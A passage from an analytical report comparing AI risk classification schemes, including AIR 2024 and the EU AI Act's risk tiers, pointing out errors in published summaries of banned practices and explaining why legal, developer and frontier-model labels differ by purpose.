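The findings reflect the situation in mid-2024. The EU has since amended the AI Act, and the US has revoked the executive order that supplied the category on workers. *AIR 2024* also left out frameworks such as OpenAI's, because they guide a company's decision to release a model rather than prohibit particular uses. For the frontier model case, *AIR 2024* lists malware among the risks but has nothing like a "Critical" grade.

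A later study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), matches 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their filings. For each matched incident, it identifies the passages that name a type of risk in the filing in force at the time and in the company's next one. This is a better check on whether companies foresee the harms that occur, although a company can disclose a risk and still do nothing about it.

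### Errors and differences of purpose

Two labels contradict each other only if they concern the same question about the same thing on the same date. By that test, some disagreements between published classifications are errors. *AIR 2024* describes exploiting people's vulnerabilities and using subliminal techniques as high-risk categories under the AI Act, but Article 5 bans these practices when they meet its conditions. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* cites assessing a person's emotional state as an example of a banned use but omits that the ban covers only workplaces and schools.

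Other differences come from how people describe the law. Gasiola and colleagues count three risk levels in the AI Act, leaving out the "limited risk" level that most summaries count as a fourth. This is reasonable because the transparency duties can also apply to a high-risk system. Neither count is wrong, but anyone merging the two sets of labels would have to convert them first.

The classifications in the table of four cases differ mostly because the schemes serve different purposes. A victim's lawyer wants to know how bad the harm was and who caused it. The maker of a hiring tool wants to know its duties before anyone is harmed, and OpenAI has to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A single label couldn't serve all of them, so the chatbot's low legal tier doesn't contradict a "substantial" severity rating.

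But a difference in purpose doesn't make the law adequate. If deaths linked to chatbots kept occurring and transparency duties did nothing to prevent them, the tier would be correct under the present Act, but the Act would still need changing. Its regular reviews may be slow to lead to changes. In a review published by the Council of the EU, the Commission considers both the prohibited practices and the high-risk uses, but notes that the Act came into force only recently. The Commission doesn't have to review the broad areas of the high-risk list until August 2028. Legislators can act sooner, as they did with nude-image apps.
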